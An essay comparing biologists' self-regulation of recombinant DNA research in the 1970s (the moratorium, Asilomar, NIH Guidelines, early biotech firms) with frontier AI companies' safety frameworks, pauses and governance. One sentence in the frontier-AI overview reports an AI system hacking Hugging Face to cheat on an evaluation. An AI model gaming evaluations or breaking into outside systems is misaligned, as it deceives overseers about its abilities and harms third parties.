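# Lessons from biotechnology's commercialization for self-governance by frontier AI developers

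## Genetic engineering since 1973 and frontier AI since 2023 in outline

Under self-governance, the people or firms doing a kind of work write the rules for it and apply those rules to themselves. Molecular biologists tried this with genetic engineering in the mid-1970s, when they halted some of their own experiments and then helped the United States government write safety rules for the rest. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have governed much of their own work since 2023 through published safety policies and promises to governments. Most of the biologists worked in universities on public grants, and companies entered their field a little later, whereas competing companies have led AI development throughout. But the biologists' arrangement has a fifty-year record, compared with about three years for the AI companies.

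### Recombinant DNA and what biologists feared

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his co-workers published an early example in 1972. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) describes it as the whole genome of a monkey virus, SV40, joined to a segment containing three genes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*).

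The technique soon became much easier. Fredrickson (1991) describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* how a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves the cut ends "sticky". Two pieces of DNA cut by the same enzyme will stick to each other, whichever species they come from. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome and can pass to other bacteria. Each plasmid held a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. They put the combined ring into *E. coli*, which copied it along with its own DNA.

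In the summer of 1973 Berg's student John Morrow, working with Cohen and Boyer, did the same with DNA from a toad. The bacteria transcribed it into RNA, the first step in using a gene. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that Morrow's experiment increased both the alarm and the commercial interest, because bacteria that could transcribe animal genes might also be used to make drugs.

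The alarm had begun two years earlier over Berg's own plans. In June 1971 another of his students, Janet Mertz, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she meant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a bacterium carrying the virus's genes might escape the laboratory and settle in people. Berg postponed the experiment.

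Nobody knew whether the danger was real. SV40 had contaminated some lots of polio vaccine, and scientists who reviewed the evidence in January 1973 saw no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received it. But many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training with germs, according to Fredrickson, and people in their laboratories handled viruses on open tables and drew up cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug in the pipette as the barrier.

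After Cohen and Boyer showed how readily plasmids could carry new genes, concern grew that harmless bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, and pass it on to other species. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to take up the matter, and the Academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues called on scientists everywhere to join them in a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt) on two types of experiment. Cohen also signed, so the signatories included both inventors of the method. They conceded that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

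Thirty years later, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments and that nobody had documented a public health hazard from the technology. This matters for any comparison with frontier AI because the biologists' precautions never had to contain the disaster they were meant for.

### NIH, the RAC and the arrival of companies

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the federal agency that pays for much of American medical research. It funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the 1970s, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and could withhold the money from anyone who ignored its rules. Berg's group had asked the NIH director for an advisory committee, and on 7 October 1974 NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). NIH's *About Recombinant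 DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* explains that the committee made recommendations to the NIH director but had no power to issue rules itself.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. Despite some loud objections, they agreed to end the moratorium and resume work under strict conditions. The RAC began turning those conditions into formal rules the day after the conference closed, and NIH issued the rules in June 1976 as the NIH Guidelines.

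The Guidelines matched precautions to the supposed danger of each experiment, on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. Biological containment concerned the bacterium itself. The lowest level, EK1, used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened version, of which on average one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment outright.

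It lifted the ban in 1978. By the mid-1980s, nearly 90 percent of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt from the Guidelines altogether, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, because experience had shown that many of the supposed risks were small or absent.

Companies fit poorly into this system from the beginning. The Guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and the worst penalty was losing it. A firm funded by private investment had no such money to lose. Commercial interest also began early. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and in 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech, a company built on gene cloning. NIH republished the Guidelines in full in January 1980 (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and that year it gave firms a formal scheme for following them voluntarily,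 since no law required them to.

Other federal agencies became involved once there were products to regulate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had authority over drugs, including genetically engineered ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated certain microorganisms for use in the environment, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversaw imports and interstate trade in farm plants, animals and microbes. The White House divided responsibility for biotechnology among these agencies in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). The agencies would work under existing statutes, as EPA's *Regulatory Framework* notes, so Congress did not have to write a new law for biotechnology.

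| Date | Biotechnology |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg's committee calls for a moratorium on two types of experiment |
| February 1975 | Scientists at Asilomar end the moratorium and set conditions for resuming |
| 1976 | NIH issues its Guidelines; Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson found Genentech |
| 1980 | NIH introduces a voluntary compliance scheme for firms |
| 1986 | The White House divides the regulation of products among FDA, EPA and USDA |
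| 2019 | NIH renames the RAC and ends its review of individual gene-transfer trials |

### Frontier AI developers and how they govern themselves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A general-purpose model can write prose, translate, program and answer chemistry questions, whereas older systems did a single job. During training, which is expensive, computers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well across large bodies of text and other material. Developers also connect finished models to software tools so that the models can carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model working this way is called an agent.

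The fears are of two broad kinds. People might use a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon, or the developer might lose control of a model that pursues a goal nobody intended. Concern about loss of control grew in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation (Cochrane 2026, *They're Building Skynet!!*, citing an Associated Press report). The biologists of 1974 had no comparable event to point to.

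The central document in a developer's self-governance is its safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards it will apply at which level of model capability. The company names in advance some abilities it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model reaches the stated level, the company has committed to applying the matching safeguards before it goes further. These might be tighter security around the model's files, or filters that block certain requests. The NIH Guidelines follow a similar logic, and Anthropic openly modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its first framework, published in September 2023, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

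NIH issued its Guidelines to laboratories that depended on it for money, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework, usually runs many of the tests itself and can change the text. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives the example of OpenAI, which added in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

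The rest is mostly promises to governments and the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading developers carried on. That July seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test models for safety before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

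In 2026 the developers themselves began to talk of slowing down. OpenAI held back its biggest training run for a few weeks because of its new model's skill at hacking. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the whole industry should moderate its pace. Among other measures, he proposed embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to admit them too. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the end of that month.

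| Date | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks for a six-month pause |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments in Seoul |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its system attacked Hugging Face |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI pauses parts of its training work |
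| September 2026 | Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord |

### Three questions for the comparison

People who compare these two histories mostly want to know whether voluntary pauses will hold, whether the public will believe advisory bodies, and whether the industry will capture its regulators. Fountain (2026) made the comparison on the US public radio network NPR on 22 October 2026, asking in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example, given that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

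A pause is hard to keep because those who observe it lose the most while others keep working. The biologists faced a version of this problem, since a scientist who waits may lose the credit for a discovery. Rodriguez points out that an AI company that pauses may lose customers, investors and its best researchers to whichever rival releases the better model in the meantime. To learn from the biologists' pause, one has to know what made it bearable for them and whether AI companies have anything like it.

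A body such as the RAC needs public trust because it can only advise. If people outside the field think its members are covering for their colleagues, its approval of an experiment will not reassure them. Berg thought the biologists had earned trust by raising the alarm against their own interest and by letting reporters watch them argue. But Yi cites later scholarship that faults the Asilomar participants for treating the problem as technical and leaving out ethical questions and most of the people the technology might affect. Embedded evaluators will face similar doubts, since working inside a company lets them see more than outsiders do but may make them look less independent.

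Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. AI chiefs' calls for restraint drew suspicion of capture almost at once. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) supports a slowdown, but lists the hope of a cosy cartel with captured regulators among its advocates' possible motives. Biotechnology executives also wanted a hand in their own rules. Richard Mahoney of Monsanto, an agricultural and chemical company, said in the mid-1980s that business could be either a partner in drawing up the guidelines or an adversary, and that regulation would come either way. His remark is equally consistent with capture and good sense, because regulators need to learn from people who know the technology. Showing capture would require evidence that the rules moved away from the public interest and that the industry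 moved them.

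## Working out who can stop the research

A pause or a safety rule has little force unless someone can halt the work of people who ignore it. In 1974 most recombinant DNA researchers worked at universities, and NIH, which funded most of their research, could withdraw the money. At a company that builds frontier AI, mainly the founders and directors can halt research. Governments could pass laws to halt research in either field, but self-governance is supposed to work without legislation.

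### University biologists and the first patent

The biologists were also used to being governed by NIH. The National Library of Medicine attributes their self-regulation partly to a sense of professional obligation and partly to their long experience of taking guidance from NIH committees.

Individual scientists could also stop their own work, though they risked losing credit for a discovery. In 1972 Janet Mertz, the student whose plans had alarmed Robert Pollack, made molecules that combined SV40 with a plasmid. If she had put them into bacteria, she might have been the first person to clone a gene. She sterilised them instead, as she told a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that August. Yi argues that the halt to tumour-virus work in Berg's laboratory left an opening for Cohen and Boyer, who worked with bacterial plasmids. They became the legal inventors of gene cloning.

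Commercial interest began before the moratorium. In May 1974 the New York Times reported Morrow's experiment with toad DNA and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who handled technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached the scientists. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the profits of basic research to private industry. On 24 June Cohen gave Stanford a formal description of the invention, a month before *Science* published the call for a moratorium that he and Boyer had signed.

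Some of their colleagues objected. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had co-written the cloning papers, refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods developed mainly with NIH money. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers wrote to a Stanford administrator about how it would look for the university to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions. According to Yi, most researchers in the field did not know about the patent until after the conference.

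So the trust that the biologists earned at Asilomar depended a little on other people not knowing about a financial interest. But there is little sign that the patent led to lenient rules. Plasmids were the inventors' speciality, and Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist in the group that drafted the proposals on plasmids, complained that people who worked with microorganisms faced the strictest prohibitions.

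Cohen defended the patent as a safety measure, telling a symposium in June 1976 that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH Guidelines. That would have given the university leverage over companies, which NIH lacked. But Stanford did not receive the patent until December 1980, when companies were already cloning genes. Reimers had conceded in 1974 that the main protection against misuse was scientists' restraint.

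### How companies entered biotechnology

In March 1975, a month after Asilomar, the US patent office initially ruled in favour of most of Stanford's claims on the technique. Yi thinks this encouraged Boyer to found Genentech the following year. The company's first $100,000 of venture capital paid for work in Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, so the early commercial research took place inside a public university.

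Three events made the business more attractive in 1980. In June the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that a living, human-made microorganism could be patented. The organism was a bacterium that Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had altered to break down crude oil. In October Genentech went public and raised about $35 million, two years before its insulin reached the market. In December Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own and license inventions made with federal grants. This largely settled Morrow's question about patenting work that NIH had funded.

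In *Interview with Professor Paul Berg* (Rose, 2001), Berg said that the United States had about 1,500 to 1,700 biotechnology companies by 2001, most of them near major research universities. He said Stanford had probably earned more than $100 million from its recombinant DNA patents. He also thought that colleagues had become more guarded about their research and that universities were pressing them to look for things to patent.

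Surveys from the 1980s partly support his view. *University-Industry Research Relationships in Biotechnology* (Blumenthal et al., 1986) surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 universities. Biotechnology researchers with industry money published and patented more than colleagues without it. They were also much more likely to report that their work had produced trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. The survey could not establish that the money caused these differences, since companies may have preferred to fund productive people who were already interested in applications.

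Krimsky and colleagues (1991), in *Academic-Corporate Ties in Biotechnology*, traced the academics who advised biotechnology firms, helped run them or held large stakes in them in the second half of the 1980s. At least 37 percent of the biomedical scientists and geneticists in the National Academy of Sciences had such a formal tie. The Academy had sponsored Berg's committee in 1974. A decade or so later, it would have had more trouble filling such a committee with people who had no commercial interest in its recommendations.

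Most of these scientists kept their university jobs, though, so NIH could still discipline a professor's federally funded laboratory even if the professor owned shares in a company.

### AI's move from universities to companies

The contrast with biotechnology can look overstated, because AI research also began in universities. As late as 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that led much of the field to adopt the kind of system behind today's models. Google bought their small company the next year.

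According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, academic groups released most significant machine-learning models until 2014. In 2022, companies released 32 and universities three. The 2025 edition attributes nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024 to industry, up from about 60 percent in 2023. The two editions count slightly different sets of models, so their figures are not directly comparable, but companies lead clearly in both.

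Researchers moved to industry too. The 2024 edition reports that in 2011 about 41 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and about the same share into academia. By 2022 about 71 percent went into industry and 20 percent into academia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in its sample of large AI machines rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Those figures describe who owns the machines, and they probably understate companies' lead in training the largest models, because few universities could pay for a single training run.

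By these dates, AI's shift was about as fast as biotechnology's. Seven years passed between the first cloning of a gene in 1973 and Genentech's share sale, and eight between 2014 and the AI companies' ten-to-one lead in models. But in biotechnology, university laboratories kept doing much of the leading research alongside the new companies, while in AI the companies took it over.

The alarm also came at a different stage. Biologists called for their moratorium about a year after Cohen and Boyer's first experiment, before Genentech existed. AI researchers and executives agreed on 23 voluntary principles in January 2017, at a Future of Life Institute conference. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* notes that the institute chose Asilomar deliberately. By 2017, companies had already been ahead for a couple of years.

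Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the AI effort also happened in a different order. The biologists stopped work first, to give themselves time for a conference, whereas the AI group held its conference and published its principles, and the institute asked for a pause only later, in March 2023. To use the biologists' method while universities still led AI, researchers would have had to pause before about 2014. The systems that now worry people did not exist then, and few would have seen a reason to stop.

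### Who can halt work at Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful example because its recent share sale revealed much about who controls it. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In 2026, Anthropic became the first big frontier developer to list on a stock exchange.

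Investors bought about 980 million Anthropic shares for $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Roughly $2 billion of that paid for shares the founders sold. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

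| | Genentech | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1976 | 2021 |
| First day of trading | 14 October 1980 | 19 November 2026 |
| Offer price per share | $35 | $83 |
| Raised in the public sale | About $35 million | $81.3 billion |
| Price at the end of the first day | About $71 | $97.17 |

Anthropic's share sale was more than 2,000 times the size of Genentech's, without adjusting for inflation. A small part of that gap comes from computing costs, which gene cloning did not have. Most of it comes from AI being much further along as a business. Genentech had no drug on sale when it listed, while Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

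Anthropic's new shareholders cannot easily overrule the founders. The Founder LLC holds 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The founders together own only about 10 percent of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 percent of the stock, but the companies that bought shares in the private placement received non-voting stock.

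On paper, a few people could stop Anthropic's research without asking investors. In some ways their task is simpler than that of the biologists, who had to persuade laboratories all over the world. But none of these people can stop OpenAI or Google, whereas NIH could apply one set of rules to every laboratory it funded.

Stopping would also be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. Its annualized revenue in October was about $81 billion. Anthropic could keep selling existing models during a halt to training, so it might survive a short one comfortably. A long halt would be harder because customers could switch to other companies while Anthropic still had to pay for computing.

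The listing did not prevent a short pause. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Smaller research projects continued. The delay shows that the people in charge of a listed AI company can hold back part of its work when they choose to, but it is little evidence of what they would do if a rival were about to overtake them.

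### Berg's warning about corporate scientists

In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured*, an essay in Nature, Berg (2008) advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the public, as early as possible, on how to regulate a new technology. Once corporate scientists came to dominate the research, he thought, it would be too late for that. People often shorten this advice, which ends the essay and is the part they mostly remember, to the slightly broader claim that self-regulation comes too late once companies dominate a field. Berg did not claim that it would be too late for a government to legislate.

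His reason was that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, so they could meet and voice their opinions, as Quartz reports from the essay. The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 did not have to resign to do so. A scientist employed by a company has to think about what the employer would lose. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the technology's risks. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and on the day of the share sale he joined a protest outside its headquarters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

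Resignations like these draw attention to a danger, but they also remove the person from the laboratory. Berg could tell his own students to stop an experiment, but Hinton had no such authority at Google after he left.

Berg's earlier accounts suggest that factors other than corporate dominance also matter. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), he and Maxine Singer, another of Asilomar's organisers, were already worried about commerce, but because ties between universities and industry might damage the openness and trust on which basic research depends. When Rose asked him in 2001 why the 1975 model would fail with current problems, he blamed hardened opinions, citing the religious dispute over stem cells as an example. In 2004 Berg listed economic self-interest alongside ethical and religious conflict. He added that Asilomar had succeeded partly because scientists settled the matter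 before a permanent opposition could form.

According to Blue and Hogan, participants at a meeting held 25 years after Asilomar to reconsider the model thought that views on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus. They also thought that commercial conflicts of interest had undermined the legitimacy of scientists governing themselves.

The biologists worked mostly in universities, depended on one main funder, and did not yet face organised opposition. All three conditions helped them, and we cannot tell from one case which were necessary. AI developers now lack all three, so if they fail to govern themselves, that will not prove Berg right about companies in particular.

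The events of 1974 also count against the strongest reading of his warning. Cohen and Boyer were pursuing a patent when they signed the moratorium letter, and Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that company representatives attended Asilomar. Some commercial interest was evidently compatible with restraint. Berg could fairly reply that he was writing about domination, and that one pending patent and a few visitors from industry did not amount to that. But he did not say how much commercial involvement would be too much.

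The concentration of AI research in a few companies might even make a pause easier to arrange. In principle, half a dozen chief executives could agree on one more quickly than hundreds of independent laboratories could, and each could order staff to comply. Berg's argument is compatible with this, because it was about what scientists could say and organise for themselves. But such an agreement would be a bargain among competitors, and the public would have less reason to trust it than it had to trust biologists who appeared to be acting against their own interest.

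Berg was probably right that much of what made Asilomar possible is lost when scientists work for companies, but he overstated the case if he meant that nothing else could take its place.

### Consequences for pauses, advice and capture

If this is right, AI researchers will rarely be able to start a joint pause themselves, as the biologists did, because they don't control the machines or the budgets. Pauses will come from executives, and most will cover a single company for a period it chooses. An industry-wide pause would require rivals to agree to it or a government to impose it. Six-week delays like Anthropic's fit this prediction, but a long halt by several competing companies, with no law requiring it, would be strong evidence against it.

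Advisory bodies will have trouble finding members who know frontier systems well and have no financial interest in them. Biotechnology had a similar problem by the late 1980s, but the RAC had by then been operating for more than a decade. An AI committee set up now would face the problem from the start. It could appoint academics, who may lack access to the newest models, or current or recent company employees, many of whom own shares.

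Regulatory capture is also easier now than it was in 1975. Officials will have to learn about the technology largely from the companies they may regulate, and those companies have far more to lose than Stanford had in one patent application. Any rules the companies propose therefore deserve close scrutiny, though a financial interest alone is weak evidence of capture. Cohen and Boyer had one too, yet the scientists at Asilomar put some of the tightest restrictions on experiments with plasmids.

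## Calling a voluntary pause as biologists did in 1974

The biologists took about thirteen months to arrange their moratorium and then kept it for about seven.

### From a conference vote to the 1974 letter

The 1974 pause grew out of the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973. Boyer told the audience that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids, and someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for time to discuss the hazards. Only half a day of the meeting remained. Fredrickson recounts that the next morning, those still present took about half an hour to vote to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. They also agreed to publish the request, and *Science* printed it on 21 September.

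In their letter, Singer and Söll warned of new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked the Academy to study the problem and recommend actions or guidelines, but did not ask anyone to stop work.

The idea of a halt came ten months after the conference. The Academy had put Berg in charge, at Singer's suggestion, and on 17 April 1974 he and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg was shocked that other scientists had by then been asking for plasmids to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. His own restraint had not stopped them from planning it, so a useful halt had to cover everyone. Berg remembered Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do such work.

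None of the seven specialised in plasmids, although they were about to restrict plasmid research. Cohen had asked to join, and Berg had turned him down. According to the writer John Lear, whose account Fredrickson repeats, Cohen then threatened to publish his own letter, and Berg responded by inviting him to sign. Boyer and two other scientists also signed, bringing the total to eleven.

Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want the letter to look like a private note between colleagues, so the Academy made the group an official committee. Its reviewers also seem to have changed the tone, from self-sacrifice by the signatories to a call on all scientists to join them. Berg's committee released the letter at a press conference on 18 July, with these requests:

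| Experiment | What the signatories asked |
|---|---|
| Making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they do not already have | Defer it |
| Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA | Defer it |
| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh it carefully first |

Other recombinant DNA work could continue. The signatories asked colleagues to wait until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They set no end date, but they called for an international meeting in early 1975, so everyone knew roughly when the pause would be discussed again.

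### How Asilomar replaced the moratorium

Three working groups drafted proposals for the Asilomar conference, and they differed over how much to worry. The group on plasmids and phages wrote a long, strict report. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood its deadline and started writing the night before the conference opened. Its report was two pages long. On the first page, most members proposed allowing nearly all animal-virus experiments under the National Cancer Institute's existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses. On the second, Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented because he wanted the experiments to wait for safer carriers (the plasmids or phages that take new DNA into a bacterium). A day later the group moved partway towards his position.

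The third group dealt with DNA from animals and other complex organisms. It sorted experiments into three main levels of hazard and assigned the highest to "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers clone pieces of an organism's whole genome. This dismayed scientists who would need space in one of the few high-security laboratories.

Physical containment depends on people using it properly, so Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for adding biological containment, with weakened carriers as well as weakened bacteria. Several phage specialists drafted a design for a safer phage overnight. Berg later thought Brenner's idea had changed many minds. It also came close to meeting one of the letter's two conditions for ending the moratorium, since weakening the organisms is a way to stop new molecules from spreading.

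The organisers spent the last night writing a statement that combined both kinds of containment. The published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), matches four levels of precaution to minimal, low, moderate and high estimated risk. It keeps a further class of experiments on hold because no available containment seemed good enough. The organisers expected to adjust the levels as evidence came in. The scheme was less strict than the moratorium for most of the deferred experiments, but it was broader because it also set conditions for animal DNA work, which the 1974 letter had left to each scientist's judgment.

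Berg had hoped to avoid a vote, because the organisers thought they would lose. Brenner forced one on the last morning by asking the participants whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people opposed the full statement. They included James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure; the geneticist Joshua Lederberg; and Cohen, who protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. The next day the RAC adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

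The biological containment was weaker than its designers believed. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, includes an interview with the Harvard geneticist George Church. Church said his group had later retested disabled *E. coli* of the kind developed after Asilomar. The bacteria could survive by feeding on the contents of ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open, which they might well encounter in a sewer or a human gut.

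### Whether everyone observed it

In his 2004 essay, Berg wrote that the moratorium "was universally observed". The National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase, and Grace accepts the claim based on Berg's writing. The claim therefore rests on one witness, Berg, who had organised the moratorium. None of these accounts mentions anyone inspecting laboratories.

Berg's memory was not perfect either. He told Grace that the drug company Eli Lilly was represented at Asilomar, but the participant list that Fredrickson reprints includes no one from the company.

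There is some direct evidence of compliance. In August 1974 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop plasmid experiments he had already begun. But some researchers in the same community had recently broken a smaller promise. From 1972 NIH asked outside researchers who wanted Lewis's hybrid viruses to sign an agreement about precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep it.

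Berg was probably close to right. The moratorium annoyed many scientists, and several complained about it for decades. One of them would likely have mentioned a flagrant breach, though a quiet one might have escaped notice.

### Why it held

Grace points out that scientists observed the moratorium without enforcement, and NIH did not attach conditions to American grants until after Asilomar. Scientists may still have complied because they worried about their next grant application, though this is a guess about their motives. Baltimore told Grace that NIH provided more than 90 percent of research funding at the time, and on the day of Berg's press conference NIH's director promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations. French scientists, however, did not have much choice, because their government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews that summer.

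The field was also fairly small. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who writes about catastrophic risks, thought this made a voluntary consensus easier. Still, Curtiss sent copies of his memorandum to hundreds of molecular biologists, and Berg told Grace that the new method was easy enough for a high school experiment. Too many people were capable of using it for the signatories to watch them all.

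Fredrickson observes that scientists can usually be counted on to announce their discoveries, because the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Anyone who broke the moratorium would therefore have had to hide the result, which would have removed much of the reason for getting it, or publish and admit the breach to the field's most eminent people. Journals helped by printing the two letters. This was a weaker measure than refusing to publish forbidden experiments, but the prospect of embarrassment may have been enough to deter violations.

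The signatories chose a narrow scope partly to win support. Baltimore later explained that people could accept the case against the two deferred types of experiment without much thought. The arguments about other animal DNA were vaguer, he said, and pressing them would have made the whole letter harder to accept. Grace quotes this interview from Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy. Biologists who agreed to wait usually had plenty of other experiments to do. Of the proposed causes, the narrow scope has the best evidence that the organisers relied on it at the time.

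The pause was also short, and goodwill probably would not have lasted much longer. On the second day of Asilomar, Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, wanted to extend the moratorium until the public had more say, but the conference never formally discussed their proposal.

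Fear of lawsuits came too late to explain the moratorium, which had already held for seven months when Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described the scientists' possible liability on the last evening at Asilomar. His talk frightened many of them, and Berg considered that session the turning point of the meeting. Their fear helps explain why they accepted rules the next morning.

Most of the evidence about fear of legislation also dates from Asilomar or later. Brenner warned the conference that the public would condemn scientists who did nothing and that government would then interfere. Before the meeting, at least one biologist, Irving Crawford, had feared that the letter and the conference would themselves invite a bureaucracy. Someone who thought that had no reason to observe the moratorium as a way of keeping government out.

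The effect of low commercial stakes is harder to test, because nobody tried a similar pause when the stakes were high. The *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* statement acknowledges that the techniques had no practical application yet. Employees of Merck, General Electric and the drug maker Searle took part, so companies were paying attention. But Berg told Grace that for five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technology, so in 1974 a company could hardly have overtaken the universities while they waited. Stanford's patent application gave the inventors a financial interest, as the previous section described, but the application did not depend on their doing the deferred experiments that winter.

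The most important background condition was probably that academic rivals wanted the same kind of credit and needed the same journals to get it, so openness and a narrow scope could keep them to the pause. A firm can keep its methods secret and still profit from its product.

### What it cost and what it left out

For some scientists the delay lasted much longer than seven months. Watson said that Asilomar depressed him because he could not see when his experiments would start. He said he ended up waiting a couple of years, during which he thought about regulations instead of science. The moratorium caused only part of this delay. The rest came from the rules that followed and the scarcity of secure laboratories.

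The process also wore people out. Boyer called the conference a nightmare and said he could not sleep. Cohen said that colleagues with contrary views had been afraid to speak. An official at the National Science Foundation later recalled Singer, one of the main organisers, saying she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years. These people had volunteered, and a field that relies on volunteers has to consider whether they would be willing to do so again.

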